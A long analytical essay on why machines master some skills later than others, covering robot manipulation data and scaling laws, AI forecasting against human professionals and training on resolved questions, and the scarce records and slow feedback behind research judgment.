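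*Maybe Data Really is All You Need* attributes the recent growth to cheaper ways of collecting data. ALOHA is a low-cost system in which a person guides one pair of robot arms and a second pair copies the movements. A mobile version with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about what a single research arm used to cost. UMI is a handheld gripper that lets people record demonstrations without a robot. The commentary, written by a researcher who previously favoured planning methods, predicts that data will eventually solve robotics. It also predicts that human demonstrations will run out, after which robots would have to learn from their own practice.

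### Scaling laws for robot data

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. In November 2025 Generalist published one for handling objects in Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*. The company had 270,000 hours of recordings from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces. It pretrained copies of its GEN-0 model on different amounts of this data, then trained each copy further on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego and packing fast food. The error measured how far the model's predicted next movement was from the real one, in recordings it had not trained on. It followed a power law:

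L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

Here *L* is the error and *D* is the number of recorded movement sequences in pretraining. *D_c* and *α* are constants fitted to the data for each set of tasks. If *α* were 0.1, doubling the data would reduce the error by 7%, and halving the error would take about 1,000 times as much data.

More pretraining also helped real robots complete tasks, in trials where the evaluators did not know which version they were watching. It helped even when there were only 5.6 hours of recordings of the task itself. The robots reached their highest success rates, up to 99% in some cases, only with the whole pretraining set and more than 550 hours of task recordings.

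Generalist also found that a model with 1 billion parameters stopped improving with more data, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. Researchers had already seen similar stalling in language models about a hundred times smaller. The company connects this to Moravec's paradox and suggests that physical skill needs more computation than abstract reasoning. That suggestion is closer to Moravec's argument about computing power than to his argument about evolution. The comparison with language models is loose, because the two kinds of model learn from different data and predict different things. Seven billion parameters is also small by the standards of language models, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that handling objects needs unusual amounts of computation.

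*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026), an NVIDIA project, is a better test of the effect of data because the researchers used the same model and tasks throughout and published the details. They collected 20,854 hours of video, covering 6,015 tasks and 43,237 objects, from cameras that people wore on their heads at home, in shops and in factories. Software estimated the position of each hand from the video and converted it into movements for a robot hand with 22 joints. Most of these estimates were noisy, so the team included 829 hours with accurate hand tracking from *EgoDex*, an earlier collection recorded with Apple's Vision Pro headset.

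The team chose five tasks that demand dexterity:

- roll up a T-shirt and put it in a basket
- separate one card from a deck and sort it by colour
- pick up fruit with tongs
- unscrew a bottle cap
- draw liquid into a syringe and inject it into another tube

The researchers also trained the robot on 100 remote-controlled demonstrations of each task, or 20 for the T-shirt. When they increased the human video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours, the average completion score rose from 0.30 to 0.71, where 1 means finishing the whole task. The score gives credit for partial progress, so it is not a success rate. Each test was small, usually ten trials for each of two training runs.

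The error in predicting human hand movements fell in a regular way:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln(D)

*L* is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual movements of the wrist and hand, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula works if *D* is in thousands of hours of video. The paper gives *D* in hours, but the error would then be negative above about 3,000 hours, which is impossible for a squared difference. With *D* in thousands of hours, the error is 0.024 at 1,000 hours and 0.015 at 20,000, and each doubling of the data lowers it by about 0.002. The error would reach zero at about 3 million hours, only six times as much data as Generalist had in April 2026, so the trend has to flatten before then.

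EgoScale is good evidence that a shortage of data was holding robots back. Its gain was also large compared with that in object recognition, where Google's team added 2.4 points out of 100 by using 250 times as many images. The two scores measure different things, but handling objects was clearly much further from the point where more data stops helping.

The kind of data mattered too. When the researchers trained a model on wrist movements but not finger movements, it often held tools too weakly or closed the hand too early. More hours of video would therefore help less if they did not show how the fingers moved.

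### Reliable robots on selected tasks

Generalist reported a large improvement in reliability in April 2026. According to Generalist's *GEN-1*, the company pretrained the new model on more than 500,000 hours of data from devices that people wore while they worked. It used no robot data until the last stage, when the model learned each task from about one hour of robot recordings. The headline result, an increase in average success from 64% to 99%, matches the average over three tasks:

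| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining (%) | GEN-0 (%) | GEN-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

The rise from 19% to 64% is the better evidence for the data-scarcity explanation, because those two versions differ only in pretraining. Between GEN-0 and GEN-1, the company added data and computing power, but also reinforcement learning and new ways of running the model, so the second rise does not show how much the extra recordings contributed.

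Generalist chose the tasks and acknowledges that others it attempted did not reach 99%. All three involve repeating one job with similar objects. The company also showed the robot folding T-shirts 86 times in a row, packing blocks more than 1,800 times and sorting car parts for over an hour, without human help. The block packing is the most convincing, since a robot that failed once in 500 attempts on average would have about a 3% chance of completing 1,800 in a row.

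A success rate of 99% may still be too low for a factory. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, nearly three times as fast as earlier models. At that speed, with no pauses, it would attempt about 2,400 boxes in an eight-hour shift and fail on about 24. Generalist gives no success rate for people at these jobs, so it is unclear whether the robot is as reliable as a trained worker.

People can also learn a simple task by watching it once, whereas earlier robots needed hundreds of demonstrations. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes an August test of this ability in a newer model. The model received a single demonstration, consisting of 3 to 12 seconds of video and recorded movements, and then attempted the task without further training. Across ten short tasks, such as opening zips and jars and taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the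 time. With five minutes of demonstrations per task and ten small updates to its parameters, it succeeded 83% of the time.

The model's ability to learn from single demonstrations emerged after more than eight months of pretraining, although Generalist did not design for it. This challenges Erdil's view that the brain's advantage at old skills comes from better learning algorithms. If training on enough varied experience makes a machine more sample-efficient, part of that advantage can also come from data. The result is limited, though, because most adults would open a jar on the first attempt without any demonstration, and Generalist says that skills learned from a single demonstration are more brittle than those the model acquires through further training.

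### The missing sense of touch

Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data. In 2025 the robot makers Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoid robots mainly on video of people at work. Brooks replied that dexterity depends on touch, which video does not record. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Muscles and tendons also sense force. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled and dropped the matches and took about four times as long.

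Brooks also compares touch with the skills machines have already learned. Engineers had spent a century developing ways to record and transmit speech and pictures for people to hear and see elsewhere, and writing had done the same for language. Machine learning started with these records and with methods for preparing them, but nobody has a comparable way to record, store and play back touch. Brooks expects the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. He discloses a commercial interest in the question, because his company sells warehouse robots on wheels.

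Brooks's argument is a version of the data-scarcity explanation, in which hours of video overstate the supply of useful data because video leaves out the most useful signal. The argument also draws on evolution, since Brooks points out that image-recognition networks copied part of their structure from the visual systems of cats and monkeys. But he is asking for better sensors and recordings, which engineers could in principle provide.

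Later evidence suggests that Brooks overestimated how much robots need touch. He had cited his colleague Benjie Holson, who proposed a set of household challenges for humanoid robots and thought that several would require a sense of force. Holson changed his mind after visiting Physical Intelligence, where hundreds of demonstrations by remote control had been enough to teach robots to insert keys and spread peanut butter using only cameras. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he had "wildly underestimated" what vision and simple grippers could do.

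The match experiment is also less decisive than Brooks suggests, because the woman did eventually light the match. She had learned the task with normal touch, but the result shows that a skilled person can do it slowly with much less touch. Recordings of people may also contain some indirect information about touch, because people adjust their grip on an object according to what they feel, and a camera can record the adjustment. Generalist similarly attributes the slow, awkward movements of remote operators partly to their inability to feel forces.

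Results from Google's July 2026 model, Gemini Robotics 2, are more favourable to Brooks. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that a humanoid with five-fingered hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Touch might explain the difference, because a person can feel a thread catch more easily than see it, but so might the need for precise alignment. The robot scored 44% at tying a rubbish bag, 40% at a task with a ziplock bag and 32% at one with a dustpan. A pair of robot arms with simple grippers scored 74% at general picking and placing.

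Poor hardware may therefore explain some of the lag. Brooks notes that nobody has built jointed fingers strong and durable enough for ordinary industrial use, and that most factories still use grippers with two parallel fingers, a design from the 1960s. Having a person operate the robot by remote control can test whether the hardware is at fault. If the person can do the task, the robot's hands and motors are good enough, and a model's failure on the same robot must have another cause. If the person fails too, the test provides little evidence about the role of either evolution or training data.

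### Robots in late 2026

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model for controlling robots that Parada (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) describes as the company's most capable. Mercedes-Benz tried it on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them. A separate model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, and the robot succeeded 96% of the time.

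In 1991 Moravec thought that a robot that could find and move ordinary chess pieces would be complicated and unreliable, so picking loose brackets out of a bin in a working factory is considerable progress. The factory trial is still a proof of concept for one kind of job, and Google has not disclosed how many attempts it counted, how long the trial lasted or whether the robot kept pace with the line. A 96% success rate means one failure in 25 attempts. In the laboratory, the company tested the model on more than 200 tasks, including tying bows on gift boxes and transferring liquids. It reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline, but a relative gain could still leave a low success rate on a difficult task.

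General language models have also begun to control robots, but their success depends heavily on how they connect to the robot. Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they had to move the joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. This is the division Moravec described between planning and movement, here within a single robot. It also follows the supply of data, because language models are trained on an enormous number of descriptions of what to do in a kitchen and very few records of the joint angles involved.

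### Comparing robots with people by experience

The evolutionary explanation would gain support if robots needed much more data than language models did to match people. Human lifetimes of experience at each skill are a fairer measure of that data than years of recordings, because people practice some skills more than others.

Someone who is awake for 16 hours a day accumulates about 117,000 waking hours by the age of 20. Generalist's 500,000 hours therefore equal the experience of about four such people, if they used their hands the whole time. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words by the same age, and DeepSeek's model trained on about 50,000 times as many. Relative to what a person takes in, language models have therefore had over 10,000 times as much data as robots. This comparison slightly overstates robots' disadvantage, because much of the text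 teaches facts that no single person knows, and a model could probably learn to write fluently from far less.

The lag in 2026 is not yet evidence that evolution gave the brain a better way of learning to handle objects. Erdil inferred that the brain has better algorithms from cases where machines did worse than people despite having more data. Robots have only just begun to have more data than a person, and their recordings still lack most of what a person feels when handling objects. If robots matched people across ordinary household jobs after a few hundred lifetimes of experience, that would show that machines need much less data to handle objects than they needed for language, and that the skill's long evolutionary history had not made it especially hard to learn. Scarce data could no longer explain the gap if robots still dropped glasses and tore bags after 50,000 lifetimes of varied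 recordings that included touch, with hands that a remote operator could use well.

A fair test would also need to cover tasks that the companies did not choose, and measure people on the same tasks. Robots can already do a few repetitive jobs with 99% success after an hour of task-specific training, but people can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make tea. GEN-1.5's 59% success rate after a single demonstration comes closer to measuring that broader skill, and repeating the test as the amount of recorded data grows would show whether the gap is closing.

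## Forecasting world events: judgment learned from slow outcomes

Forecasting is probably the closest to research judgment of the skills machines have already learned. To estimate the chance that a ceasefire will hold, a forecaster has to weigh scattered and partly unreliable evidence. Most forecasters cannot fully explain why they chose 30% rather than 40%, and they may wait months to learn the outcome. But forecasting has a clear score, so researchers can compare machines with people.

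Forecasting elections and share prices is a recent human skill, so the evolutionary explanation implies that machines should master it early. The feedback explanation implies that they should master it late, because outcomes arrive slowly and a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was sensible. The data-scarcity explanation gives no firm prediction, since news archives are enormous but contain few records of how forecasters reasoned.

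### Machines against professional forecasters

AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The Cup is a seasonal contest on the forecasting website Metaculus, open to people and machines. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reports that no AI had won it before. The best AI in the spring Cup came third, behind two people. Each season has only about fifty questions, and Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck plays a large part. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) likewise compares the Cup to an exhibition match rather than a strict test, although he works with Preseen, a company that enters it.

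Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison, in which ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots answer the same questions as teams. In the spring 2026 round, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. It also chose the bots by their results on other questions, so a bot could not get onto the team through luck on the shared ones.

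On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome and the probability the professionals gave it. If the two probabilities are equal, the score is zero. If the bots gave 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.75), or about −22.

| Round | Bots' average score | Bots' typical probability for the actual outcome, relative to the professionals' |
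|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 82% |
| January–April 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| May–August 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025, which the bots found harder, so their drop early that year does not necessarily mean that they got worse. By 2026 they had gained back much more than they lost. In the latest round the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, describes as far from statistically significant. His p-value of 0.935 implies that the true gap could be about six points in either direction. The four best individual forecasters were all professionals, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

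The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July using a different test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the result. It argues that AI forecasts rely on market prices, so they move with the market even when there is no real news. It also cites the professionals' large lead on Metaculus, but that lead had almost disappeared by spring 2026. Its point about time is harder to answer, because the Metaculus questions resolve within months and provide little evidence about forecasts five years ahead.

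De Neufville had doubted that machines would catch up, because they lack the tacit knowledge people get from living about how things usually go. He now thinks this matters less than he believed. People often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long, but an AI agent can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one Cup question, Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. If he is right, machines have matched the results of human judgment partly by replacing it with analysis. That works well for elections, which have many precedents, but it may work less well for a new line of research, which may have very few.

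### Training on questions that have already resolved

A model can practise forecasting on questions that have already resolved. Developers can give it only the news from before a chosen date, ask for a probability and grade the answer immediately. Because training doesn't have to wait for events to unfold, the model can learn from thousands of outcomes in one run.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters this way. They collected 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. For each question they picked a random date between its opening and its scheduled close, and retrieved news headlines from before that date. The model reasoned about the question, gave a probability *p* and received this reward:

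R = −(p − y)²

Here *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% gets a reward of −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it does not. The average reward is highest when the model reports the true chance, so exaggerating lowers it. The Brier score is the same number without the minus sign, so lower is better. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

The formula that DeepSeek used to train its model on mathematics made the forecasting model's predictions too extreme, because it divides each reward by the spread of rewards within the group. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening and the model's forecasts range from 90% to 96%. If the event happens, the 96% forecast scores only 0.0084 better than the 90% forecast. If it doesn't, the 96% forecast scores 0.1116 worse, a gap about 13 times as large. Over ten such questions, the one large loss outweighs the nine small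 gains, which correctly pushes the model towards caution. Dividing by the spread gives all ten questions about equal weight, so the nine gains outweigh the loss and push the model towards bolder forecasts. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and the model gave some merely unlikely events a probability of exactly zero. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%.

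Turtel and colleagues got their best result with another method that avoids the division. They also added 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question. The table shows the results on 1,265 later questions. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities differ from how often the events happened.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
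|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market, and the small model then outperformed o1, a leading model of the time. A single version trained on only the 10,000 market questions scored 0.199, so some of the gain came from the extra questions and the averaging.

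Each outcome provides very little information, which is why training needs so many questions. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who answers 70% will have an average Brier score of 0.21, and one who answers 60% will average 0.22 (lower is better). On a single question, the first forecaster's score is better by 0.07 if the event happens and worse by 0.13 if it doesn't. It takes about 340 such questions for the average difference to be twice its standard error.

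*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) proposes training on the prices of busy prediction markets instead of final outcomes. A price of 70% gives the model a much less noisy target than a yes-or-no outcome. But the price is itself a human judgment, so the model learns to agree with the crowd, even when the crowd is wrong. Silver and Sutton described this limitation of human grading, which only actual outcomes can correct.

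Later work has trained models to gather evidence as well as weigh it. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model trained on more than 2,100 resolved Polymarket questions, running its own searches restricted to earlier information. Training cut its search attempts from 3.8 to 2.25 per question. The trained model scored 0.254 on 265 test questions, against 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5. On the scale that Turtel and colleagues use, answering 50% every time would have scored slightly better than either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) reports a stronger result. A small model, trained to forecast with tools that return only information from before a given date, was about as accurate as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at a medium setting, for a fifteenth of the cost.

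Training on resolved questions clearly improves forecasting, but it may not explain most of the bots' improvement on Metaculus. Hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in the spring round, and the leading bot makers who answered a survey all used general models from OpenAI. Those models may have learned some forecasting from resolved questions, but their skill could also come from broader improvements in reasoning and search.

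### The danger of leaked answers

Grading forecasts of past events is only fair if the model has not seen the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on data from after that date may remember the answer instead of forecasting it. Such leaks make a model look more accurate in tests than it is. They do more harm in training, because the model is rewarded for finding or recalling the answer and may learn little about forecasting.

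Search results can leak answers even when the search engine restricts them by date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows a search returning an article on how the Electoral College works, which was relevant to the query only because of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The choice of questions can also give answers away. Suppose a prediction market has a question on whether something will happen before 2030, and a 2025 collection of resolved questions includes it. The answer must be yes, because the question could not resolve to no until 2030.

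Turtel and colleagues took precautions against each of these leaks. They dated every test forecast after the last training question had resolved. They kept only test questions that were scheduled to close by the time they built the collection, and used another model to look for headlines that revealed later events. They also showed the model each training question only once, in order of date, because it began to memorise the outcomes on a second pass.

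A new company, Epochal, is trying to make much older questions usable. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026), it has archived more than a trillion web pages from the past thirty years, so that an AI agent can search the web as it was on a chosen date. Its demonstration question, set on 31 December 1995, is whether a computer can beat a chess champion. The archive can keep later pages out of the search, but any model pretrained on recent text has already learned that Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before 1996. With an ordinary model, the archive is usable only for questions about events after the model's training data end.

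*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained a model on questions that were still open when it answered them, so no search could find the outcome. But grading such forecasts by what happens still requires waiting for the events. The questions written for the paper resolved within three to seven days, which is too short for many of the things people most want to predict.

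### Slow feedback and missing feedback

Forecasting shows that slow feedback matters much less where an archive of clear outcomes exists. An archive cannot make up for missing feedback, where nobody observed the result or people cannot agree on it. Researchers often have neither an agreed result nor a large archive.

Prediction markets specify in advance what counts as a yes. This is difficult even for concrete events, and Metaculus had to cancel 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 bot tournament. Nobody writes such rules for whether a research question was worth asking, and the answer can change over time. Convolutional networks, for example, did not transform computer vision until 2012, so a grade given to research on them in 2000 would have been far too low. Developers can use citations as the training reward instead, but citations are only a proxy for a question's worth.

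Research also provides fewer comparable cases. Someone who chose ten projects a year would need 34 years to collect the 340 outcomes in the example above, and a project's success depends on funding, skill and luck as well as on the choice. Pooling the records of many researchers would help, but research projects differ from one another far more than questions about whether a bill will pass.

The hardest missing data to get are the outcomes of options not taken. A forecast on Polymarket rarely affects the event, so one recorded outcome can grade any probability a model gives. A proof checker can also grade a proof that nobody has tried before. But if a model recommends an experiment for 2015 that nobody ran, the archive has no result for it. The recorded projects are also an unusual sample, since researchers had already judged them promising enough to pursue.

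A machine could try to forecast what the missing experiment would have found. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists such conditional forecasts among the main open challenges for AI forecasting. Mantic's model made 100,000 forecasts of revenue and earnings for S&P 500 companies under 50 scenarios, each time both as if the scenario happened and as if it did not. Only one forecast in each pair can ever be compared with a real outcome, so nobody can score the difference between the two, which is what someone choosing between options needs to know.

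## What each explanation predicts for research judgment

Research judgment, like mathematics, is a recent skill in evolutionary terms. But its outcomes arrive slowly, as in forecasting, and people have recorded little of it, as was true of robot manipulation until 2025. The explanations therefore disagree more sharply about research judgment than about skills machines have already learned, and each prediction depends on a step that could easily be wrong.

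### Two readings of the evolutionary explanation

Organised science is about 400 years old, far too young for natural selection to have made people better at it. If recent skills are easy for machines, they should acquire research judgment early. Erdil reached a similar conclusion in December 2024. His list of work that machines would take over sooner begins with abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research. He argued that these skills are new, that natural selection has probably never favoured good researchers directly, and that people report large gaps between typical researchers and the best ones. He called the shortage of good data the "only roadblock" and thought developers could probably get around it by paying people to produce data and generating more by machine.

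Part of this forecast has since proved correct in mathematics. But deciding which theorem deserves a year's work may not be abstract reasoning in the way that proving one is. Erdil's remarks about senior managers suggest that AI will master that kind of decision later. He considers running a large organisation another recent skill, one that people are bad at and differ greatly in. Yet he expects AI to help managers rather than replace them, partly for social and legal reasons and partly because data on management are especially scarce. Like managers, people who choose research projects make a few large decisions and seldom write down their reasons. If a lack of data is the only obstacle, the forecast depends on how quickly developers can produce the data, which evolutionary history can't help us predict.

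Research judgment may instead draw on very old abilities. Animals also have to decide what to explore, notice when something around them is out of place, and give up on a patch of ground that yields no food. A scientist who stops to look at an odd measurement, or drops a project that is making no progress, may be using the same abilities to set goals and find things interesting. If so, the evolutionary explanation predicts that machines will master research judgment late, well after the technical work.

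Narayanan goes further and suggests that no reasoning is separable from this older base. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he points out that the paradox, taken at face value, implies that machines will automate scientific research before they automate folding clothes. In his experience, many AI researchers expect something like this because they generalise from chess and other closed domains to open-ended ones. The proofs of 2026 count against the strongest version of his view, since the systems that found them had no evolutionary history of seeing and moving. But a formal proof is also a closed problem, so the proofs don't undermine his distinction between closed and open-ended domains. Language models may also have absorbed some of the older knowledge from the enormous amount people have written about the physical world.

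The argument that research judgment relies on ancient abilities also has a weakness. Any inherited sense of what is interesting is suited to bodies, food and other animals. An untrained person can't use it to pick out which experiment on a new alloy will be informative, and a metallurgist needs years to learn that. People may inherit the drive to explore and a good way of learning from exploration, rather than the judgment itself.

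The evolutionary explanation can therefore yield either prediction, depending on whether the skill is described as doing science or as deciding what to explore. It predicts nothing unless the description is chosen in advance. Performance in programming, where scoring is quick and records are plentiful, would help to separate the two readings. If the obstacle is a lack of ancient abilities, machines should be poor at noticing anomalies and abandoning hopeless approaches even there.

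### The missing record of research reasoning

The data-scarcity explanation predicts that machines will acquire research judgment late, because the published record leaves most of it out. Renee Wegrzyn, a co-founder of the start-up Transfyr, told The New York Times (2026) that she once spent three years in a research post and that the work ended up as a three-page paper. A paper describes the experiments that worked and the argument that connects them, but seldom the rejected ideas, the failed attempts or the moment when the researchers changed their minds.

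Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, measured how much of the research process is preserved in one well-documented field. They searched for the code behind about 15,000 papers from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Researchers often keep code in a Git repository, which stores every saved change with its date, so its history can show what a team tried and in what order. About a third of the papers had a matching repository, but most of those histories contained fewer than five changes from before publication or covered less than a month. Only 599 papers, about 4% of the total, had a usable history.

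A language model grouped the changes into 13,271 research decisions, such as replacing a method or adding an experiment. The teams kept 76.3% of these to the end, replaced 12.1%, and abandoned 11.5% without replacing them. The abandoned decisions number about 1,500, or two or three per project, which must be a small fraction of the ideas the researchers rejected. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimates in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that someone who invests in brainstorming will have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they try. Ideas that a team dismisses in conversation never reach the code, and the code rarely shows why a team changed its approach.

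A model learned something from even these partial trails that it did not learn from papers. Gong and colleagues used one language model to distil general advice from the trails of 19 projects, and separately from finished papers. A small Google model then read the first one to three decisions of other projects and predicted the next decision, with or without the advice. A third model scored each prediction from 0 to 4 for how closely it matched what the team had done.

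| Advice given to the model | Average score (0–4) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| From finished papers | 1.33 |
| From trails, with the decisions in random order | 1.35 |
| From trails, with the decisions in their real order | 1.62 |

Advice from papers helped when the model had seen only one decision, but on average it made no difference. Advice from the trails lost nearly all its value when the decisions were in random order, which means that much of the useful information was in how one decision led to the next. This is good evidence that the published record lacks something a model can learn from. But the score measures how closely a model's decision resembles the human one, not how good the decision is, so a model could score well by repeating a team's mistakes.

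Papers also omit much of what a reader needs to repeat the work. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined 8,921 requirements for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4% of them.

Several groups are now trying to record what papers leave out. At Transfyr, scientists wear head cameras and narrate their experiments. One session showed that a technician known for her good results was letting a reaction run for 120 seconds instead of 90, and that her mistake improved the experiment. In *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works* (2025), the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, asks Congress for $2 billion over eight years to fund laboratories that would do serious research and record all of it, from body-camera video to keystrokes.

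Cameras mostly capture skill at the bench. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied tacit knowledge for over 50 years, told The New York Times that he was optimistic about Transfyr because it works in molecular biology, a mature field. He doubted the approach would reveal much in fields where scientists disagree even about which experiments are important, which is where research judgment matters most.

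Conversations are a better record of choices, and researchers who work through an AI agent now leave a written one without trying. *Metacognitive Steering* (Karpf, Reth and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset that the company Autopoiesis Sciences built from scientists' sessions with its AI research assistant. It includes moments when a scientist rejected a plausible explanation, questioned an assumption or changed direction. Liu and colleagues built a background program that records each decision and dead end as a researcher works with a coding agent. They observe that earlier ways of preserving failures, such as journals of negative results, gave researchers an extra task with no reward.

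AI agents also leave complete records of their own research. *Scientist World* (2026) preserves about 6,400 hours of it, with an average of 25 experiments and 3.7 idea revisions per attempt. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (Bansal and Balaji, 2026) contains 558 full trajectories. These records show how current models make decisions, so a model that only imitates them will not acquire judgment that those models lack. For *IdeaTrail*, Guo (2026) used models to write 1,170 research histories backwards from finished papers and proposals. The models invented the dead ends, and every history leads to work that a person had already selected.

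Hardly anyone recorded research decisions before 2025, but the supply of records is growing as researchers move their work into conversations with AI agents. If that continues, the data-scarcity explanation will no longer give a reason to expect machines to master research judgment late.

More records may still not teach a model good judgment. Air Street Press' *AI needs science's search history*, an investor's newsletter, describes a laboratory that never uses an expensive kind of electron microscopy because it doesn't own the microscope. A model trained on the laboratory's records could conclude that the technique is rarely worth using. The newsletter suggests paying laboratories to occasionally run their second-choice experiment, so that the records include outcomes for some of the options they would otherwise have dropped. Records of failure can also narrow a model's search. When Liu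 and colleagues gave agents a history of failed attempts, the agents made faster progress, but the history could discourage a capable agent from trying anything outside it.

### Quick scores and slow verdicts

The feedback explanation makes different predictions for different parts of research judgment. An experiment that trains a small model or measures the yield of a reaction returns a number within hours or days, so a machine can learn which designs work. But the worth of a question may not be clear for years, and a researcher who drops a project usually never learns whether it would have succeeded.

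Interpreting results falls somewhere in the middle. Karpf and colleagues note that a failed experiment may refute the hypothesis or merely expose a variable nobody had considered, and the result itself does not show which. Researchers can often find out with a follow-up experiment, but somebody has to judge whether it is worth doing.

A researcher who sees the outcomes of two projects a year will have seen 40 after twenty years. Olah gives a similar figure, a few pieces of feedback a year, because testing an idea properly often takes months. DeepSeek's R1-Zero had about 5.3 million graded solutions in one training run, over 130,000 times the researcher's 40 outcomes.

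Forty outcomes are too few to test even one simple rule. Suppose that projects that begin from a surprising result succeed 60% of the time and other projects 40%, and that the researcher tries 20 of each. The expected difference is four successes, but chance typically moves it by about three. The better kind of project has about a 13% chance of doing no better than the other over the twenty years. The researcher would need 96 projects, which would take 48 years, for the expected difference to be twice its standard error. If the success rates were 55% and 45%, it would take almost 200 years.

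Machines can work faster than people, though. The attempts in *Scientist World* took 5.4 hours on average, so one agent could finish 40 of them in nine days. The feedback explanation predicts a long delay only if outcomes that are slow for people are also slow for machines, which is true of clinical trials but not of experiments that run entirely on computers. Even so, in each *Scientist World* attempt, the agent worked on a fixed problem and was scored on how much it improved on an earlier result. An agent can learn from 40 such outcomes which methods raise the score, but not whether the problem was worth solving.

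### How people learn from so few outcomes

If 40 outcomes are too few to learn from, experienced researchers should be little better than beginners at choosing projects. Yet students compete to work with supervisors known for good judgment. Either researchers learn from much more than final outcomes, or these supervisors' judgment is worse than their reputation suggests.

People do learn during projects. The projects that Gong and colleagues studied contained a median of 15 decisions, so 40 similar projects would contain about 600 decisions, many with visible effects within days. People can also review a failed project to find the decision that probably caused the failure.

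This higher sample efficiency fits poorly with Erdil's combined account, in which the brain's better learning algorithms serve mainly old skills. If people learn a recent skill such as research from very few examples, they are presumably using a general ability to learn that is much older than science. That would support the reading in which machines master research judgment late.

Apprenticeship also provides feedback. Olah suggests that a student write down research ideas and have a mentor rate each one from 1 to 10, which takes far less work than testing them. Suppose a mentor judges five ideas a week as good or bad for 45 weeks a year. Over a four-year doctorate, the student gets 900 judgments but sees only eight project outcomes. Even if the mentor is wrong 30% of the time at random, the 900 judgments carry as much information as more than 100 perfect ones. A mentor also passes on lessons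 from projects the student never saw.

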